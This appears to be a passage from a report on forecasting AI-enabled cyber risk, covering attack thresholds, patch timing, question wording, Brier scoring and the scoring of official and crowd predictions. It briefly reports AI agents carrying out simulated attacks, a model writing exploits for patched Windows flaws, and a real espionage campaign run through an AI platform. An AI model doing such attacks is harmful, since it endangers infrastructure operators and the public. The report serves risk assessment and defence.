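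According to GovAI, the main constraint is the ability to coordinate different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Suppose an attack has to succeed independently at 50 sites. With a 90% chance at each site, the whole attack works about 0.5% of the time. Raising the chance to 99% at 49 sites helps little if the last one is out of reach, but raising it to 99% at all 50 makes the attack work about 61% of the time. A broad improvement in reliability could therefore matter much more than one brilliant exploit.

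The report concludes that grid attacks causing $100 billion of damage are a poor threshold for introducing costly safeguards. AI that let less skilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably pose worse dangers in other areas, and the most capable states may already be able to carry one out but fear retaliation. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage look considerably easier and may be a more useful threshold.

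An estimate of harm also has to weigh the size of a disaster against its probability. Fortune (2015) reported on a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's in which a cyberattack left 93 million Americans without power and cost insurers as much as $71 billion. Lloyd's used a benchmark of one such event in 200 years, which makes the expected insured loss about $355 million a year. If AI made the event ten times as likely, the expected loss would be $3.55 billion a year, although most years would still have no such attack.

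### Do defenders gain as much?

Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders would respond, because they thought attackers probably adopt AI faster. That may be true at first, but defenders have the advantage of being able to use AI to find and fix flaws before they release their software. Halstead and Righetti expect this to start helping about 6 to 12 months after new AI tools appear, as new versions of software replace old ones. Major attacks also prompt people to improve security. Lone hackers regularly launched large worm attacks until about 2005, when better defences made this much harder.

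Defenders gain more if they find the same flaws as attackers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which defenders fix 60 and attackers find 20. If the two sides search independently, about 8 of the attackers' 20 will remain open. If both find the easiest flaws first, defenders will fix all 20. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI models may find many of the same flaws, but different prompts and tools could reduce the overlap.

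The main reply is that a fix protects nobody until they install it. A published fix can also help attackers to locate the flaw. For a flaw that attackers learn about in this way,

days exposed = days until the user installs the fix − days until attackers have an exploit

with both counted from the fix's release. If a company takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, exposure rises to 29 days. The company would have to install the fix by day 11 to be as safe as before. Writing the fix faster does not shorten this period.

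The time attackers need to exploit a newly fixed flaw has already fallen. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos Preview produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recent Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the fix's release. The data on how quickly defenders install fixes are older and less clear. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took about 100 days or more to install a typical fix. In 2021, owners of Microsoft Exchange servers fixed 80% of them within 10 days, but that fix was unusually urgent because attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

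Halstead and Righetti conclude that AI will probably increase the risk from worms for the first few weeks or months after a new capability arrives, and that the longer-term effect is unclear. Slow patching strongly supports the short-term conclusion, but it does not show that attackers keep their advantage. Automatic updates could shorten the delay, and developers could give defenders access to a new model first. The median respondents in the worm survey thought that a four-month head start would reduce the risk, though several doubted that it would be enough. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing support those doubts.

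Better defences also cost money, which Lukosiute and colleagues count as part of the damage from cybercrime. In the example at the start, defenders cut annual losses from $60 million to $40 million. If the extra protection cost them $25 million a year, the total would be $65 million, and counting only successful attacks would understate how much AI had harmed them.

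## Collecting and scoring forecasts from people

A human forecaster should be able to beat a trend line, which takes almost no effort to extend. People can do so when they know something that isn't in the data. In July 2026, the average open-weight lag could be used to predict the next strong open model's release only to within a range of several months, but Moonshot AI had announced that Kimi K3's weights were due that month. Judgement is the only option when there are hardly any data, as with destructive worms, or when the outcome depends on someone's decision, such as whether a company withholds a model.

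But judgement can make a forecast worse. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The best score on Cybench was 35% when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, and the result was 82%, so the median forecaster expected little more than half of the rise. From the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI guesses that the main causes were that some people argued from the test's difficulty instead of extending its trend, and that many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were hardly sceptical about AI in general.

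Experts have made similar mistakes about games. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) recalls that less than two years before a computer beat the best Go players, some experts thought this was a decade away. Observers then predicted that a similar victory in the video game StarCraft II would take five years, and it took eighteen months. These examples are memorable and so not a fair sample of forecasts, but they are a reason to record the forecast from extending the trend first, adjust it only for a stated reason, and later score both versions. Trends also change, as AISI's doubling time did, so it is worth scoring forecasts from more than one trend.

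### Writing a question that can be resolved

To *resolve* a question is to decide what the answer turned out to be, which requires a date, a threshold and a named source. In 2022, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked whether the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center would report at least $9.0 billion in victims' losses for that year. Reported losses rose from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $10.3 billion in 2022, so the answer was clearly yes.

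The answer to a clear question can still be hard to forecast. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025), a crowd-forecasting project, asked how many victims of data-leaking ransomware the website Data Breaches Digest would count in August 2025. The count was 449 in August 2024, 965 in March 2025 and 528 in April 2025.

Neither question is about AI. A question about AI also needs a rule for deciding whether AI was involved. Suppose the question is whether an "AI-enabled" attack will cause "significant disruption" by 2027, with neither term defined. A state-backed group then uses a chatbot to translate a phishing email, breaks into a ministry's network and stops its payroll system for three hours. One judge answers yes, because AI helped and the system stopped. Another answers no, because the group could have hired a translator and the staff got their pay the next day. Both answers are reasonable,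 so nobody can score the forecasts.

RAND tried to solve this problem in a question about state-backed attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 1, 2026. The attack had to use AI substantially, but credible reports calling it "AI-assisted" or something similar were enough evidence. An outage of two hours, a loss of more than $1 million or a forced shutdown could each count as disruption.

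These definitions make the question much easier to score, but they also change what it measures. The payroll attack could count if journalists called it AI-assisted, while a blackout caused with AI would not count if nobody found any trace of the model. AI use could realistically go undetected in this way. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign only because the attackers used Anthropic's own platform.

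A stricter rule would rely on investigators instead of journalists. For example, the question could be whether the FBI, CISA or the NCSC will state in writing by December 31, 2027 that an AI agent broke into an electricity or water company and cut off at least 10,000 customers for at least two hours. This rule would miss some real cases, but two judges would nearly always agree on the answer.

Official statistics are another possible source. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the FBI's figures for 2025 are the first to list AI-enabled cybercrime separately, with 22,364 complaints and more than $893 million in losses, about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI. These figures could rise simply because people become more aware of AI, since victims who don't realise that a voice on the phone was cloned can't report it as such.

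Sources can also disappear. One question in the 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category, so the question had no answer. A good question states in advance what happens if its source disappears.

A precisely worded question can still exclude an event that many people would have wanted to count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

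### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 15% scores (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 if the event does not happen and (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225 if it does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

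Under this scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 15% and says so, their expected score is 0.15 × 0.7225 + 0.85 × 0.0225 = 0.1275. If they say 5% to sound more confident, it worsens to 0.1375, and if they say 30% to sound more alarmed, it worsens to 0.15.

A single score is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 15% chance still happens about one time in seven, and a good forecast will then look bad. The Brier score is also poor at separating forecasters of rare disasters. If one of twenty possible disasters happens, a forecaster who gave each a 5% chance has an average score of 0.0475, and one who gave each 0% has 0.05. The scores are almost the same, although the second forecaster's advice would have been much more dangerous. A logarithmic score, which takes −ln of the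 probability given to what actually happened, would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty.

### How expert predictions have fared

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would let more people attack, more often and against more targets, with spear phishing as a leading example. By early 2023, when the five years ended, evidence from phishing supported the prediction about capability but not yet the one about crime. The prediction is also hard to refute because it applied only if defenders failed to develop adequate defences, and if attacks don't increase, the defences may have been adequate.

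In one of the scenarios Brundage and colleagues described, neural networks improved fuzzers, and criminals used the resulting exploits to spread ransomware to hundreds of millions of devices. Nothing like this happened within five years, and neural fuzzers showed little clear advantage. But it would be unfair to count this as a failed prediction, since they wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts".

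The time limit was not entirely clear either. In a University of Cambridge announcement (2018), co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described what the world could look like in "the next five to ten years". The choice of limit affects how to score the prediction that AI would speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities. Language models began to find serious flaws in large numbers in 2025 and 2026, after the five-year limit but within the ten-year one.

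Brundage and colleagues also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. The 62% is the share of respondents who said yes, so it can't be read as a probability. If every respondent had thought the chance was 55%, all of them could have answered yes. The survey also set no threshold for "use", so an experiment by one criminal might have been enough. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI attack by February 2018, but they noted that such attacks could be hard to distinguish from human work or simple automation.

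Two years later, Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University concluded that machine learning would not fundamentally alter the stages of an attack in the near to mid term. They thought conventional automation already served most attackers well, and that learned tools required scarce data and expertise. Their prediction described the next five years or so well, but they didn't specify when the "near to mid term" would end or what would count as a fundamental change. Even the attacks of autumn 2026 mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, so someone could still defend the prediction today.

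Their reasons now look weaker than their conclusion. A general language model comes already trained, so attackers need no data of their own, and RAND's re-test suggests that they may need little expertise. Buchanan and colleagues did anticipate that novices might someday have easy-to-use tools. They thought the biggest long-term change could come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error, and they discussed language models mainly as a way to write phishing emails. Today's agents are language models, but developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say whether this prediction was right.

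### Scoring official assessments

The NCSC uses standard terms for probability, and the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* gives a range for each. "Unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, and "almost certain" means about 95% or more. These ranges make it possible to score some of the agency's judgements. The first two judgements in the table come from *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, and the other two from *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025.

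| Judgement | Probability | Result by December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced uses of AI in attacks before 2025 | 25–35% | No publicly known case | 0.06–0.12 |
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | 95% or more | Too vague to judge | none |
| Finding and exploiting flaws is the most significant use of AI in hacking | 80–90% | Looks right | 0.01–0.04 |
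| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | 25–35% | Depends on the definition | 0.06–0.12 if no, 0.42–0.56 if yes |

The second judgement is the boldest, but it includes no number, and no available count separates attacks caused by AI from other attacks. The NCSC also wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would "indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. By that rule, any rise in serious cybercrime would confirm the forecast, whatever its cause.

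The 2024 assessment also rated how much AI would help each type of attacker. It predicted no uplift in lateral movement for less skilled criminals. Some of the accounts that Anthropic banned in 2025 and early 2026 used AI for lateral movement, which makes the prediction look doubtful but doesn't show that AI helped them. The ratings also have no units. "Moderate uplift", for example, ranks below plain "uplift". The whole assessment assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", without specifying what would count as one.

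The judgement about fully automated attacks has a probability and a rough date, but it is unclear what would count as such an attack. If an attack in a test counts, the judgement has already failed, because AI agents completed long simulated attacks on their own in 2026. If only a real attack with no human involvement counts, the judgement may well turn out to be right, since people still made a few decisions in the espionage campaign of 2025. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" includes 2027 itself.

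The NCSC also predicted that skilled attackers would need to "remain in the loop". After RAND's re-test, this is the official prediction closest to being plainly wrong, although RAND used test systems and the NCSC was writing about advanced attacks. The NCSC did well in predicting that AI would mostly enhance existing techniques rather than create new ones. The agency's own account of the autumn attacks supports this, but an independent assessment would be better evidence.

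The most recent warning is also the hardest to score. On June 22, 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said in a joint statement that they expected frontier models to exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

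Later events fit this warning, including the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November. But the warning shouldn't count as a successful forecast, because it is hard to name a result that would have proved it false. The agencies didn't define a transformation or say whose expectations they meant, and "months" isn't a clear deadline, since it could mean even 20 months. The statement was mainly a call for companies to improve their security, and it may have been useful for that.

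CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* gave a more specific version of the forecast, in which the public would have broad access to the leading models' hacking abilities "within the year". This version would be much easier to score, but the official text does not include the time limit. CyberScoop also noted that the agencies did not specifically cite any classified evidence, so outsiders have no particular reason to think the forecast rested on better information than their own.

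### Forecasts with a score

The table shows three questions that have probabilities and clear outcomes.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will people widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025? | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Will a state-backed, AI-enabled attack significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 1, 2026? | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
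| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium in 2025? | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

Two users of the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), wrote the first question, and 84 people answered it. The crowd's score is excellent, but a forecast of 0% would have scored better, so the score shows only that the crowd did not raise a false alarm.

The second is the RAND question, on which 67 people made 327 forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative reports a final forecast of 4%, the last before the question closed. By then almost no time remained for an attack, so the 4% probably reflects doubt about how RAND would judge past events, or old forecasts that people had not updated. A fairer test of foresight would be to score the forecast from a fixed date, such as one month after the question opened, or to average the daily scores.

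The way a site combines its forecasts can also affect the score. dschwarz and will_aldred asked a similar question about whether an AI cyberattack would steal more than $10 million of intellectual property. In late 2024, the median of 63 forecasters was 5%, but the mean was 10.1%, because a few people gave much higher answers. The median would score better if there was no such theft (0.0025 against 0.0102), and the mean would if there was one (0.81 against 0.90).

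The third question comes from the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. The median forecast was on the right side of 50%, but OpenAI sets its own risk levels, so the question was partly about a company's decision. The same survey asked about OpenAI's ratings for biological and similar weapons, where the median was 30%, and for model autonomy, where it was 65%. OpenAI raised both. The average Brier score for the three ratings is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but they do show that the cyber result alone makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were across the three ratings.

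Epoch AI found that forecasters predicted AI's test scores more accurately than its effects in the world, probably in part because they had less reliable data on the effects. For example, they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasts of cybercrime probably have the same problem.

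### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. In one question, it asked for the probability that an AI-driven event of any kind would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

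These figures are not forecasts of a cyber catastrophe. Cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure were among the causes forecasters mentioned most often, followed by military systems. The two thresholds are also far apart. A single transport accident could kill 50 people, while $100 billion is about ten times the damage from NotPetya. Someone could therefore answer 70% and still think a $100 billion cyberattack very unlikely.

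A separate question was about cybercrime. It asked for the losses that the FBI would report if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. These are the experts' median forecasts:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
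| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts' 2031 figure is 52% higher with rapid AI progress, a rough estimate of how much they think faster progress would add. The figure covers fraud as well as hacking, and many respondents expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause.

Losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing by about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, which is higher than either forecast. Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expects growth of only about 22% a year. That may be right, since growth has already slowed from 49% in 2022. But the Cybench forecasters also expected less than the trend suggested, so the $87 billion figure is worth considering alongside the panel's figures. The experts also gave a one-in-four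 chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion if AI progress is rapid.

The FBI's total for 2026 will be the first test, but it may not be very informative, because extrapolating the trend gives about $27 billion, between the two forecasts. Nobody can score the 52% difference directly, since at most one of the two scenarios will happen.
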